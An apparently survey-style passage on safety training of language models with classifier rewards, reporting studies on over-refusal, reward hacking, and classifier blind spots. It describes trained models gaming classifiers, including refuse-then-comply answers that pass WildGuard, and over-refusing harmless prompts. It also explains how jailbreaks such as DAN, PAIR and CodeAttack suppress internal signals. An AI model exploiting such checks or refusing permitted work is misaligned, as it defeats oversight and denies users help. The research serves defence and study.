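*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains that the algorithm adjusts the weight λ during PPO training, so that harm counts for more when the average cost is above the limit. Suppose d is 0, a harmful answer has R = 3 and C = 2, and a refusal has R = 0.5 and C = −1. With λ at 2, the harmful answer scores −1 and the refusal scores 2.5. With λ at 0.5, the harmful answer scores 2 and the refusal scores 1. Qwen's researchers set their ceilings of −10 and −5 by hand, which is simpler but gives no control over the overall rate of harm.

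A limit on average cost also allows a few very harmful answers if many others are very safe. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists later methods that address this, including one that replaces the average with a high-confidence guarantee.

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI split the safety score into smaller parts. A language model graded each answer by estimating the probability that each of about 20 statements was true of it, such as that it contains a short apology, criticises the user or complies with the request. The total reward added a weighted sum of these probabilities to an ordinary helpfulness score. The researchers fitted the weights on sets of four synthetic answers per prompt, so that ideal answers ranked above clumsy refusals and clumsy refusals ranked above harmful content.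 People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to tune the grading model's instructions.

In these rules, a content policy sets which prompts the model should refuse, and the statements describe how a good refusal reads. For self-harm, the ideal is an empathetic refusal to give methods.

Mu and colleagues compared the result with a model trained on human safety preferences and with one trained only for helpfulness. Human evaluators gave these scores:

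| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

In an earlier run, a model trained on the human data refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation and scored perfectly on safety, much as Qwen's guard-only model later did. The researchers found that the human data contained too few examples in which a refusal of a harmless prompt was ranked low. The grader's ability also mattered, since larger graders reduced over-refusal while safety stayed about the same.

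### Over-refusal on borderline prompts

Even a reward that penalises refusals of harmless prompts may not prevent over-refusal. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained two chat models with GRPO on a mixture of 40% harmful, 30% borderline and 30% general prompts. For harmful prompts, the reward was one minus the probability of harm; for the others, it was one minus the probability of a refusal. Jev, a commercial classifier, supplied both probabilities, except in one version that used WildGuard. Another version added a helpfulness score to the reward for harmless prompts.

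The table gives percentages from two runs of each version. The win rate compares the model's answers to general instructions with those of the original model, so 50 means no change. OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless prompts that are easy to mistake for harmful ones.

| Model and reward | Harmful requests that succeed (HarmBench) | OR-Bench-Hard refusals | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before training | 28.7 | 28.7 | 50 |
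| Jev | 4.0 / 15.3 | 25.6 / 15.7 | 22.7 / 34.1 |
| Jev and helpfulness | 1.7 / 3.3 | 42.8 / 22.9 | 59.4 / 53.2 |
| WildGuard | 4.0 / 6.3 | 59.1 / 19.6 | 40.3 / 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before training | 24.0 | 17.9 | 50 |
| Jev | 5.3 / 4.7 | 47.8 / 76.9 | 16.8 / 19.7 |
| Jev and helpfulness | 2.7 / 11.7 | 70.2 / 26.6 | 44.1 / 46.5 |

Without the helpfulness score, both models gave much worse answers to ordinary instructions, so rewarding an answer for not being a refusal is evidently not enough to keep it useful. Including the score restored most or all of the lost quality, but it did not reliably reduce refusals of borderline prompts. In all four runs, the Qwen model refused more of these prompts after training, despite the penalty.

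The results of the two runs often differ. With the same reward, the Qwen model refused 70% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts in one run and 27% in the other, so someone who trains only once could draw the wrong conclusion about a reward.

### Rewards or examples for reasoning models

*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) directly compares rewarding safe answers with training on written ones in reasoning models. Both methods used prompts from STAR-1, a safety dataset whose written answers came from DeepSeek-R1. The reward came from a general model of human preferences, not a safety classifier. On AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses risky requests, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rose from 0.26 to 0.59 with the written answers and to 0.66 with the reward. Its GPQA score fell by 1.7 points with the written answers and held steady with the reward. None of the benchmarks tested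 over-refusal, so some of the additional refusals may reflect a general increase in caution.

Chen and colleagues found that the better choice depends on the model. They compared GRPO with ThinkSafe, the method that finetunes a model on its own refusals after Llama Guard 3 has checked them, and with their own method, Beacon. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful answers on HarmBench, followed by the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused:

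| Model | Before training | GRPO | ThinkSafe | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.2 / 0.8 | 32.6 / 0.8 | 9.6 / 2.8 | 3.2 / 1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1 / 0.4 | 27.7 / 2.0 | 9.1 / 1.2 | 4.0 / 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 57.0 / 1.2 | 31.9 / 6.4 | 40.2 / 0.4 | 30.9 / 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 52.3 / 0.4 | 18.8 / 25.6 | 27.1 / 1.6 | 20.9 / 0.4 |

GRPO barely improved the Qwen models, and ThinkSafe worked far better on them. On the DeepSeek models, GRPO reduced harmful answers more than ThinkSafe did, but the larger model then refused a quarter of harmless prompts. ThinkSafe may be weaker on the DeepSeek models because it depends on a model's ability to refuse when told to.

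Beacon deals with the all-unsafe groups by giving the model a safe answer to learn from. For each harmful prompt, it supplements the GRPO objective with the ordinary finetuning loss on a reference answer from the ThinkSafe data. This loss still has a gradient when all the advantages are zero. In a test on Qwen3-8B, adding it raised the share of safe answers to harmful prompts during training from 24% to 50%, but also raised over-refusal from 10.2% to 14.4%.

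Two further changes reduced over-refusal to 1.2%. The first is a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour on harmless prompts only. The second is a reward that depends on the type of prompt. Answers to harmful prompts are scored for safety alone. For answers to harmless prompts, the reward is the lower of the safety score and the average of the safety, usefulness and honesty scores. For example, a needless refusal that scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 on these gets a reward of 0.5, instead of the 0.9 it would get for safety alone.

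The reward model and the main judge, Llama Guard 3, both derive from Llama 3, so they could share errors. But the averages barely changed when GPT-6 and human annotators rescored the Qwen3-8B results. Beacon's combined rate of harmful answers and over-refusal was 1.9% when scored by Llama Guard, 2.1% by GPT-6 and 1.9% by the annotators.

Three other methods for repairing zero advantages did not supply safe answers, and they performed no better than plain GRPO. When a model always answers a prompt harmfully, the refusal apparently has to come from a source other than the reward.

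### Runs that start from a base model

A base model is the hardest case for this kind of training because it may almost never refuse. In *AlphaAlign*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) nevertheless trained the base version of Qwen2.5-3B using reinforcement learning without written safety answers, in a run they call AlphaAlign-Zero.

A prompt template addresses the lack of refusals by instructing the model to reason about whether a question is safe and, if it isn't, to respond with a sentence like "Sorry, I can't comply". The model therefore has a fair chance of refusing from the start, and PPO can reinforce correct refusals. A refusal adds a fixed amount to the reward on a harmful prompt and subtracts the same amount on a harmless one. The reward doesn't use a safety classifier, because the prompts come labeled as harmful or harmless and a small program detects refusals by matching set phrases.

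The trained model was safer than Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Qwen's own finetuned version, and its over-refusal rate kept falling during training. Unlike the guard-only model, it didn't collapse into refusing everything, because the reward was symmetrical. The safety test is not fully independent, though, because it applies the phrase matching first and then Llama Guard 3.

The result also fits the finding that base models already hold most of the information needed to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The reward only has to connect that information to a refusal, and the template supplies the refusal's wording. A safety classifier could replace the ready-made prompt labels, but the model would be rewarded for refusing harmless prompts that the classifier wrongly flags.

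In a similar run at OpenAI, Mu and colleagues applied their rule-based rewards to a model finetuned only for helpfulness, without first training it on any ideal refusals. It became safe but over-refused more than the version trained on them. Refusals were probably not rare to begin with, because the starting model wasn't a base model and helpfulness training alone had already made its answers mostly safe.

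*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) takes the more usual approach for base models such as Llama-3-8B. It has the instruction-tuned version of the same model answer harmful prompts, with an added instruction to analyse how and why each request is harmful, and then finetunes the base model on the answers. This avoids the exploration problem but requires a safety-aligned model.

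## How trained models exploit the classifier's errors

When a classifier's verdict is the reward, a harmful answer that it labels safe can earn as much as a refusal, so training can make such answers more common. This is an example of reward hacking, in which the reward goes up while the quality it is supposed to measure stays the same or gets worse.

The effect is easy to see in school mathematics, where anyone can check the answers. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen models with GRPO on word problems. The reward was the probability that another language model, the judge, gave to the solution being correct, without access to the right answer. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of the smaller model's test answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. More accurate judges were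 harder to exploit. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the share accepted rose from 47% to 58%, and accuracy was the same at the end of training as at the start. Even that judge accepted a solution that was right in every step except the last, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31.

Hacking can go much further if the model already produces the exploit often. In a small experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the automatic checker accepted 69.5% of the test answers before GRPO began, although 30.5% were correct. After the model was trained on only 320 sampled responses, the checker accepted 99.4% of the test answers, although 2.2% were correct.

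Safety training should be less vulnerable in one respect, because almost any chat model can refuse a request and so has an easy, legitimate way to earn a high score. A small model trained to solve problems may be unable to solve them however the trainer rewards it.

### The share and the amount of harm that passes

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee and colleagues looked for reward hacking in safety training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 300 GRPO steps, sampling eight responses to each of 32 prompts per step, or 76,800 responses per run. Most runs used Jev as the reward, and two used WildGuard. Jev, from the company TypeSafe, returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and does not generate text.

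Systems that use a safety classifier often accept its confident labels and send the uncertain ones to a stronger judge. If p is the probability the classifier assigns to an answer being harmful, its confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p. Lee and colleagues set the cut-off for Jev at 0.93, the lowest value at which its confident labels were at least 95% accurate on 100 test items. An answer with a p of 0.04 therefore passes as safe, while one with a p of 0.3 counts as uncertain. A harmful answer that passes this way is a confident miss, and the system never sends it to the stronger judge.

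Two reference judges, Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored the training answers without affecting the reward. Their labels gave two measures for each run:

- share = confident misses / harmful answers
- amount = confident misses / all answers to harmful prompts

The share of harmful answers that the classifier confidently passes can rise during training even as the number of these misses falls. In one Llama run, Qwen3Guard labelled 10.3% of the answers to harmful prompts as harmful during the first 50 steps, and Jev confidently passed 14.3% of those. That is 1,030 harmful answers and about 148 confident misses per 10,000 answers. In the second half of training, there were 300 harmful answers and 54 confident misses per 10,000. The share rose to 18% because confident misses fell by almost two thirds while the other harmful answers fell by 72%.

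A rising share is therefore weak evidence of reward hacking. A rise in the number of harmful answers that the classifier misses is better evidence.

### Probabilities and yes-or-no rewards

Lee and colleagues compared two ways of turning Jev's output, the probability p that an answer was harmful, into a reward for answers to harmful prompts. One reward was 1 − p. The other was 1 if p was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The table shows the Llama results in percent, with Qwen3Guard as the reference judge. Each cell compares the first 50 steps with the second half of training.

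| Reward | Harmful answers | Share that passes | Amount that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, first run | 10.3 → 3.0 | 14.3 → 18.1 | 1.48 → 0.54 |
| Probability, second run | 13.9 → 4.0 | 12.5 → 32.1 | 1.74 → 1.30 |
| Yes or no, first run | 17.1 → 16.5 | 14.1 → 23.9 | 2.41 → 3.93 |
| Yes or no, second run | 19.5 → 12.4 | 10.3 → 30.2 | 2.00 → 3.74 |

The amount fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability, across both models and several training settings. The drop was statistically significant in seven of them. With gpt-oss as the reference judge, the amount fell in ten of the 11.

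With the yes-or-no reward, the amount rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points, and both increases were significant. Benchmarks alone would not have revealed the problem, because the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench still fell, from 28.7% to about 16.5% in both runs.

The form of the reward matters, probably because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, which can turn small differences into large advantages. Suppose a group contains four refusals with a p of 0.01 and four subtly harmful answers with a p of 0.05, and Jev confidently passes all eight. The probability reward gives the refusals 0.99 and the harmful answers 0.95, which become advantages of +1 and −1. The yes-or-no reward gives all eight answers 1, so every advantage is zero and the group doesn't push the model towards refusing. Under the yes-or-no reward, 92% of Llama's groups for harmful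 prompts had eight identical rewards, compared with 70% to 75% under the probability reward.

However, the comparison is incomplete because Lee and colleagues tried Jev's yes-or-no reward only on Llama. When they used yes-or-no verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, the amount rose in both Llama runs and fell in both Qwen runs, but none of these changes was significant. A probability reward is also not enough to prevent hacking, since Wang's mathematics judges gave probabilities and were still hacked. Wang trained without a KL penalty, which may have made the hacking worse.

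Medical and mental-health prompts were only a tenth of the harmful prompts but accounted for over a third of the total increase under the yes-or-no reward. The increase was 5.2 and 6.7 points on these prompts and little more than one point on the others. The gpt-oss judge found no significant change on the medical and mental-health prompts, so some of the increase may reflect Qwen3Guard's boundary between acceptable and unacceptable medical answers. A trainer building a medical assistant would need people with medical knowledge to check this.

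### Answers that refuse and then comply

The two WildGuard runs, both on Llama, show how a reference judge can also miss the hacking. Harmful answers, as judged by Qwen3Guard, fell to 0.4% and 0.6% of answers to harmful prompts, while the share that WildGuard confidently passed stayed at about 0.2%.

By the gpt-oss judge's labels, however, the amount rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one run, which was a significant increase, and from 1.18% to 1.54% in the other, which was not. Most of the answers behind the rise began with a refusal and then gave the user what they had asked for. Feng and colleagues had misled WildGuard by adding refusals to harmful responses, and here a model produced such answers during training. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such answers unsafe.

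No person checked these answers, so gpt-oss could be wrong about them. But StrongREJECT, a separate test with its own grader, also points to a problem. The StrongREJECT harmfulness score rose from 0.018 before training to 0.046 and 0.031 after it, while the HarmBench success rate fell to 4.0% and 6.3%.

The model still became safer overall. The published figures imply that the share of answers gpt-oss labeled harmful fell from about 10% to 3% in the first run. However, WildGuard classified about two thirds of the remaining harmful answers as safe with high confidence, so it could no longer do much to reduce them, either as a reward or as a filter on the finished model.

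### Blind spots that classifiers share

A second classifier can check the responses that the first one passes. This works well only if the two make different mistakes, so Lee and colleagues compared three classifiers on 267 harmful responses from WildGuardTest. They treated the least confident 19.4% of each classifier's labels as uncertain and counted the errors among the rest.

Llama Guard 3 confidently missed 10.9% of the harmful responses, Jev 11.2% and WildGuard 12.4%. Llama Guard 3 raised only four confident false alarms, WildGuard one and Jev none. Nearly all the confident errors would therefore reward a harmful answer.

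Of the 30 harmful responses that Jev confidently missed, Llama Guard also missed 15 and WildGuard missed 16. If the classifiers' errors were independent, each would have missed about three. A trainer who assumed independence might expect about 1% of harmful responses to get past both Jev and Llama Guard, but 5.6% did. Adding Llama Guard only halved the number that got past Jev.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found a similar overlap outside safety. They had Jev and three general-purpose language models grade essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers. On Jev's most confident errors, 96% of the language models' verdicts matched Jev's, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors were independent. The models came from different companies and could reason before answering, which Jev can't do, but this made little difference.

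Some shared errors may be mistakes in the human labels. If three classifiers independently label a response safe and the benchmark labels it harmful, the classifiers could be right. Such labeling mistakes would make the classifiers' blind spot look larger than it is.

Raising Jev's cut-off from 0.93 to 0.99 reduced its confident misses to 1.9% of the harmful responses, but 63% of all responses then counted as uncertain. A newer version of Jev had almost as many confident misses as the old one (29 instead of 30). Repeating the check on all 4,324 test items cost $0.14, so a trainer can easily afford to do it whenever the classifier changes.

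### What two human annotators found

Because the reference judges make mistakes too, Lee and colleagues had two people label 200 answers from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs. Both runs used Jev's probability and a stronger KL penalty than the main runs.

Sixty of the answers had been confidently passed by Jev but labelled unsafe or controversial by Qwen3Guard. In the final human labels, only eight of these (13.3%) were harmful, with a wide 95% interval of 5.0% to 23.3%. Of the 18 that Qwen3Guard had labelled unsafe, the category used to calculate the share and the amount, two (11.1%) were harmful. Qwen3Guard therefore appears to overstate the number of confident misses by a factor of seven to nine.

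This makes the problem much smaller in absolute terms. Late in these two runs, the amount of harm passed, as measured by Qwen3Guard, would fall from just over 1% to about 0.12%. If the same correction applied to the yes-or-no runs, their late figures would fall from nearly 4% to about 0.4%. Nobody labelled answers from those runs or from the ones that used WildGuard, so the right correction for them could be quite different.

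The audit also doesn't show whether Qwen3Guard's overstatement of the misses grew or shrank during training, because it sampled only the end of training. If Qwen3Guard overstated the misses by the same factor throughout, the direction of each change would still be correct. But training changes how a model answers, which could change how often Qwen3Guard misjudges those answers.

The two annotators often disagreed, even though they followed the same guidelines. Their agreement score was 0.21, not far above chance. When they disagreed, the final label followed one designated annotator, which made 13.3% of the 60 answers harmful. That share rises to 33.3% if an answer counts as harmful when either annotator labeled it harmful.

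This affects one of the study's more alarming results. Jev confidently passed ten answers that the final labels marked as harmful. GPT-4o-mini flagged none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both flagged the same one. The two annotators never both labelled one of these answers harmful, so the models may just have agreed with the annotator who didn't label them harmful on borderline cases. But the result could also mean that even the strongest models miss the same kinds of harm as Jev.

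Eight of the ten were among the 60 that Qwen3Guard had flagged, so both classifiers must have labeled the other two safe. After weighting by how common such answers were, the researchers estimated that 0.1% of this much larger group was harmful. That is close to the corrected amount of 0.12%, so the reference judge may have missed about as much harm as it found. This estimate is very rough because it is based on only two answers.

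### The cost in helpfulness

On harmless prompts, Jev's reward penalised only refusals, so a short, careless answer scored as well as a good one. Llama's average answer to a set of general instructions shrank from 444 tokens to 183 in one main run with the probability reward and 283 in the other. At all 15 checkpoints tested with this reward, Llama's answers lost to the original model's more often than they won.

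The version with a helpfulness score, which restored much of the lost quality, used this reward for harmless prompts, where h runs from 0 to 4:

r = h / 4 − p(refusal)

With a refusal probability of 0.02, a good answer with an h of 3.6 earns a reward of 0.88, and a careless one with an h of 1.2 earns 0.28. The amount of harm that Jev passed still fell in all four runs with this reward. Over-refusal also remained a problem on XSTest's harmless prompts, where Qwen refused 8.4% before training and 24.4% and 10.4% after.

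Using GPT-4o-mini to judge the uncertain answers made over-refusal worse for Llama models. In the human audit, GPT-4o-mini flagged seven of nine harmful answers in the uncertain group, but also 58% of the harmless ones. Llama models trained with it refused 49.7% and 39.3% of the borderline prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, while those trained with the plain probability reward refused 25.6% and 15.7%.

Lee and colleagues added the helpfulness score only for harmless prompts. The hybrid reward in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* also applies a helpfulness score to harmful prompts, which is riskier because a harmful answer that the classifier misses keeps its full helpfulness score. If such an answer gives detailed instructions, it could well score higher than a safe one.

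Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, tested a similar combination without any training. They sampled 256 answers to each harmful prompt from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, discarded those that Llama Guard 3 gave a p(safe) below 0.95, and chose the remaining answer that a reward model scored highest. With one reward model, the share of chosen answers that were harmful rose from 9.1% for a single sample to 13.4% for 256. With a different reward model, it fell to 6.8%. Llama Guard missed the same harmful answers in both cases, so the difference came entirely from how the reward models ranked the answers.

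Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger sample can make the classifier's rare misses more likely to be selected. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are harmful, pass the classifier and outscore every safe answer. The chance of drawing at least one is 63% in 100 samples and 99% in 500. Reinforcement learning also favours high-scoring answers, so it could have a similar problem if the helpfulness score ranks harmful answers highly.

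### Evidence from other training runs

*Jev-as-a-Reward* used only two runs per reward, too few to rank the rewards with much confidence given how much results differed between runs. Results also varied widely within a run. When GPT-4o-mini judged every answer to a harmful prompt, one Llama model complied with 73% of HarmBench requests at step 100, 1.7% at step 200 and 7.7% at step 300. The experiments covered only single exchanges and models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, trained with LoRA. A larger model might find more ways to exploit a classifier or learn more easily to refuse.

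A rising reward from a safety classifier doesn't guarantee safer answers on other prompts. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the average classifier reward on 40 validation prompts rose from 0.845 at step 50 to 0.906 at step 150, then fell to 0.817 by step 300. The rate of unsafe answers in a separate chat test did not detectably improve. The model may have learned safe answers that didn't carry over to other prompts, so this isn't necessarily reward hacking.

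There is also evidence of real gains. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, each of which wrote attacks and then answered them. Half of the starting prompts were harmless. WildGuard labelled each prompt and response as harmful or harmless, and each response as a refusal or not. In its attacking role, the model was rewarded for getting harmful answers to harmful prompts and needless refusals of harmless ones.

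The models did better under judges not used in training. HarmBench's classifier showed that one automated jailbreak method's success rate against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 30.5% to 18.5%, and another's fell from 55.5% to 33.6%. The model also answered slightly more of XSTest's harmless prompts than before. When the researchers replaced WildGuard with Qwen3Guard as the reward, results improved on eight of 11 safety measures. If the original gains had come from exploiting WildGuard's particular errors, changing the classifier should have removed them.

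That argument is weaker if the two classifiers share errors, and both passed most of the refuse-then-comply answers that gpt-oss found in Lee and colleagues' experiment. Under the paper's theorem, every response is safe if neither side can do better by changing its strategy, but "safe" there means that the reward model gives a score of at least zero. A harmful answer that the reward model misses therefore counts as safe, and the attacking side earns nothing for finding one.

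## Whether a classifier can replace a safety-aligned model

In a finetuning pipeline, a safety-aligned model can both detect harmful prompts and teach the model being finetuned how to refuse them, while a safety classifier can only detect them. STAR-DSS, for instance, takes its scores from a classifier but needs an aligned reference model to preserve refusals. A classifier could replace the aligned model altogether only if it detected harm about as well and the refusals came from another source.

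Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, come closest to testing whether a classifier can replace a safety-aligned model. They finetune a base model with the help of Ref-Teacher, a safety-aligned model that both filters out harmful prompts and distills its safety alignment into the base model. They also try Llama Guard as the filter. They have since revised the paper, and a few of the results below appear only in the earlier version.

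### The refusal feature

Ref-Teacher detects harmful prompts without generating a label. It uses the refusal feature, which is the difference between a model's average internal activations on harmful and on harmless prompts:

R = (average of f(x) over harmful prompts) − (average of f(x) over harmless prompts)

Here f(x) is the vector that one chosen layer of the model produces at the last token of prompt x. A new prompt's score is the cosine similarity between its f(x) and R, which is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Prompts that score above a cut-off count as harmful.

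Suppose the layer produced only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) on harmful prompts and (1, 2) on harmless ones. R would be (2, −1). A new prompt with activations (4, 1) would have a similarity of 0.76 to R, and one with activations (1, 3) would have a similarity of −0.14, so a cut-off of 0.5 would flag only the first.

The idea comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which found that chat models' refusals depend largely on one such direction. Removing it from the activations stops a model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. The direction also appears in base models. In all four models tested, the base version's activations had high similarity to the direction on harmful prompts and low similarity on harmless ones, much like the chat version's. Safety training therefore seems to connect an existing distinction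 between harmful and harmless prompts to refusal, which agrees with Lee and colleagues' probe results.

The distinction is sharper after safety training, though. Ham and colleagues used the refusal feature to separate harmful prompts from BeaverTails and harmless ones from Alpaca. Accuracy was 82.4% in the base version of Llama 3 8B, 94.4% in Meta's Instruct version and 99.8% in Ref-Teacher. They chose the cut-off that gave each model its best accuracy, so all three figures are somewhat optimistic.

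The base model's accuracy also depends heavily on the choice of harmless prompts. In the 2025 experiments, it was 97.7% with school mathematics problems but 61.3% with film reviews; guessing would have given 50%. The Instruct model's accuracy with film reviews was 94.8%. A trainer who has only a base model can't rely on its refusal feature to filter a customer's data.

### Training the teacher

The study assumes a provider that has a base model, 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 5,000 harmless prompts with helpful answers, but no safety-aligned model. The provider first trains a copy of the base model to be the teacher, using the loss

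L(teacher) = L(align) + λ · L(separate)

L(align) is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the 10,000 pairs, so it teaches the copy to refuse the harmful prompts and answer the others. L(separate) pushes the two kinds of prompt apart in the activations. For a harmless prompt s and a harmful prompt u, it is

|1 + cos(f(s), R)| + |1 − cos(f(u), R)|

The loss is zero when the harmless prompt's similarity to the refusal feature is −1 and the harmful prompt's is 1. If the similarities are −0.2 and 0.4, the loss is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. The weight λ is only 0.1, because too large a weight could disrupt activations the model needs for other things.

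The refusal feature isn't reliable until the model has learned some refusals, so training begins with L(align) alone. After 30 harmful and 30 harmless prompts, the program computes R for the first time and adds the second loss. It then recomputes R from each new batch of 60 prompts, because training keeps changing the activations.

The provider starts without an aligned model but has made one by the end of this stage. It needed the 5,000 refusals to do this.

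### Filtering and distilling

The provider then freezes the teacher and finetunes a fresh copy of the base model on the customer's data and the safety data together. The loss is

L = (1/N) Σ wᵢ · CEᵢ + α · T² · (1/M) Σ KLⱼ

The first sum runs over the N customer examples, and CEᵢ is the ordinary loss on example i. The weight wᵢ is 0 if the prompt's similarity to the refusal feature is above 0.9, which removes the example from the loss, and 1 otherwise. The second sum runs over M safety examples, and KLⱼ measures how far the model's token probabilities are from the teacher's on example j. The temperature T can flatten both sets of probabilities, but the best results came with T at 1, which leaves them unchanged. The best value of α was 0.1.

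The paper says the cut-off of 0.9 maximises recall, but this is backwards, because a higher cut-off flags fewer prompts. A cut-off of 0.9 still works because the teacher's training has already moved the scores of almost all harmful prompts close to 1. With cut-offs from 0 to 0.9, between 0.5% and 1.4% of answers were harmful, with no clear trend.

Ham and colleagues use the teacher's probabilities instead of written refusals because of a problem they call gradient conflict. Two gradients conflict when their cosine similarity is negative, which means a step that reduces one loss increases the other. When they trained a base model on customer data and written refusals together, 35% of the gradients conflicted if the customer data was clean and 46% if half of it was harmful. Matching probabilities should reduce the conflict, because the model no longer incurs a large loss for beginning with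 "I can't" when the written refusal begins with "Sorry".

However, the rate of gradient conflict is a poor predictor of the outcome. In runs that started from safety-aligned weights, fewer than 5% of gradients conflicted, yet the resulting models were less safe and worse at the customer's task at every mixture of harmful and harmless data.

### Detection compared with Llama Guard 3

The revised paper compares the teacher's refusal feature with Llama Guard 3 as released. These are the F1 scores:

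| Prompts | Llama Guard 3 | Ref-Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 64.1 | 93.4 |
| ToxicChat | 57.0 | 87.0 |
| JailbreakBench | 88.7 | 79.8 |

The BeaverTails result is the least surprising, since the teacher trained on other prompts from that dataset and Llama Guard 3 follows Meta's policy. ToxicChat is a better test because the teacher never trained on it and the prompts in it come from real users. The lead there is 30 points, but Llama Guard 3 is one of the weaker classifiers on ToxicChat. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Qwen3Guard scored 82.8 in loose mode. Against that score, the lead would be about four points if the two tests used similar samples.

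Llama Guard 3 outperformed the teacher by nine points on JailbreakBench. The benchmark pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on similar topics, so topic alone is little help in telling them apart. The teacher learned from harmful BeaverTails questions and everyday Alpaca instructions, which differ in subject as well as in harmfulness, so it may have learned partly to recognise subjects.

The 2025 experiments also show a sign of this. The teacher flagged nearly every harmful prompt in the customer data and only 0.14% of news articles, but it also flagged 23% of the harmless prompts from AlpacaEval, a varied set of general instructions. A customer building a general assistant would lose a lot of useful data. Llama Guard 3's confident errors on WildGuardTest were mostly failures to flag harmful content, so the two kinds of filter can err in opposite directions.

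An aligned model isn't necessarily a better detector than a classifier. With about 10,000 training examples, the teacher outperformed a general-purpose classifier on two collections of prompts and did worse on one. Finetuning a classifier on the same data could give it the same advantage.

### Latent Guard

A provider that already has an aligned model may not need to train a separate detector. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., NeurIPS 2025) used the activations of ordinary chat models to detect harmful prompts.

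They examined activations at two positions in the input, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole input, which includes the markers that a chat template adds after the instruction. At the end of the instruction, the activations grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model went on to answer still resembled other harmful requests. At the end of the template, the activations grouped by whether the model was about to answer or refuse, so the same request resembled harmless ones that the model answered.

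Subtracting the averages at the end of the instruction gives a harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues found that in Llama 2 its cosine similarity to the refusal direction is only about 0.1, so the two are nearly at right angles. To check that the two directions work differently, they added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a request to make a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to the model's activations changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

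(Ham and colleagues take their refusal feature from the last token of the query. If that is the end of the instruction, the feature may measure harmfulness more than refusal, despite its name. For a filter this would be an advantage.)

Latent Guard classifies a prompt by whether the model's activations at the end of the instruction are closer to those for harmful prompts or harmless ones. Using Qwen2's activations, it correctly classified about 75% of the persuasive rewordings of harmful requests that had got past Qwen2's refusals, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. It also did well on harmless prompts that the models had wrongly refused. Its performance across jailbreak types was comparable to or better than Llama Guard 3's.

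The harmfulness signal in these activations also hardly changed when the researchers finetuned models to accept harmful instructions. Tian and colleagues reported a similar result, but they fitted new probes to each damaged model. A provider could in principle keep using Latent Guard on a model whose refusals have failed, although it is safest to filter with a frozen copy of the model from before finetuning.

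However, rewording a request can suppress the harmfulness signal itself. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked the harmfulness and refusal signals in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under three jailbreaks. DAN, which gives the model a persona without rules, suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place. PAIR, which rewrites the request, suppressed the harmfulness signal but left the refusal signal in place. CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code, suppressed both. A detector that reads the harmfulness signal from the prompt should catch DAN but would probably miss PAIR and CodeAttack.

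In the model's responses, the harmfulness signal returned strongly under DAN and PAIR and more weakly under CodeAttack. Training data usually includes responses, so a filter could also use the activations from them. Chua and colleagues didn't test this, but their result suggests that Latent Guard's weakness with disguised prompts would matter less for filtering a dataset than for screening live traffic.

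### How much a Llama Guard filter achieves

Detection matters here mainly for its effect on the finished model. Ham and colleagues tested this with customer data that mixed GSM8K mathematics problems and harmful BeaverTails examples. They used a version of Llama Guard that they had adapted to BeaverTails and Alpaca, the same sources the teacher had trained on. When half of the data was harmful, these were the percentages of harmful answers afterwards:

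| Training | Starting weights | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | Safety-aligned | 71.3 |
| Ordinary finetuning after the adapted Llama Guard filter | Safety-aligned | 1.5 |
| Customer data and safety data together, no teacher | Base | 7.3 |
| Ref-Teacher | Base | 0.9 |

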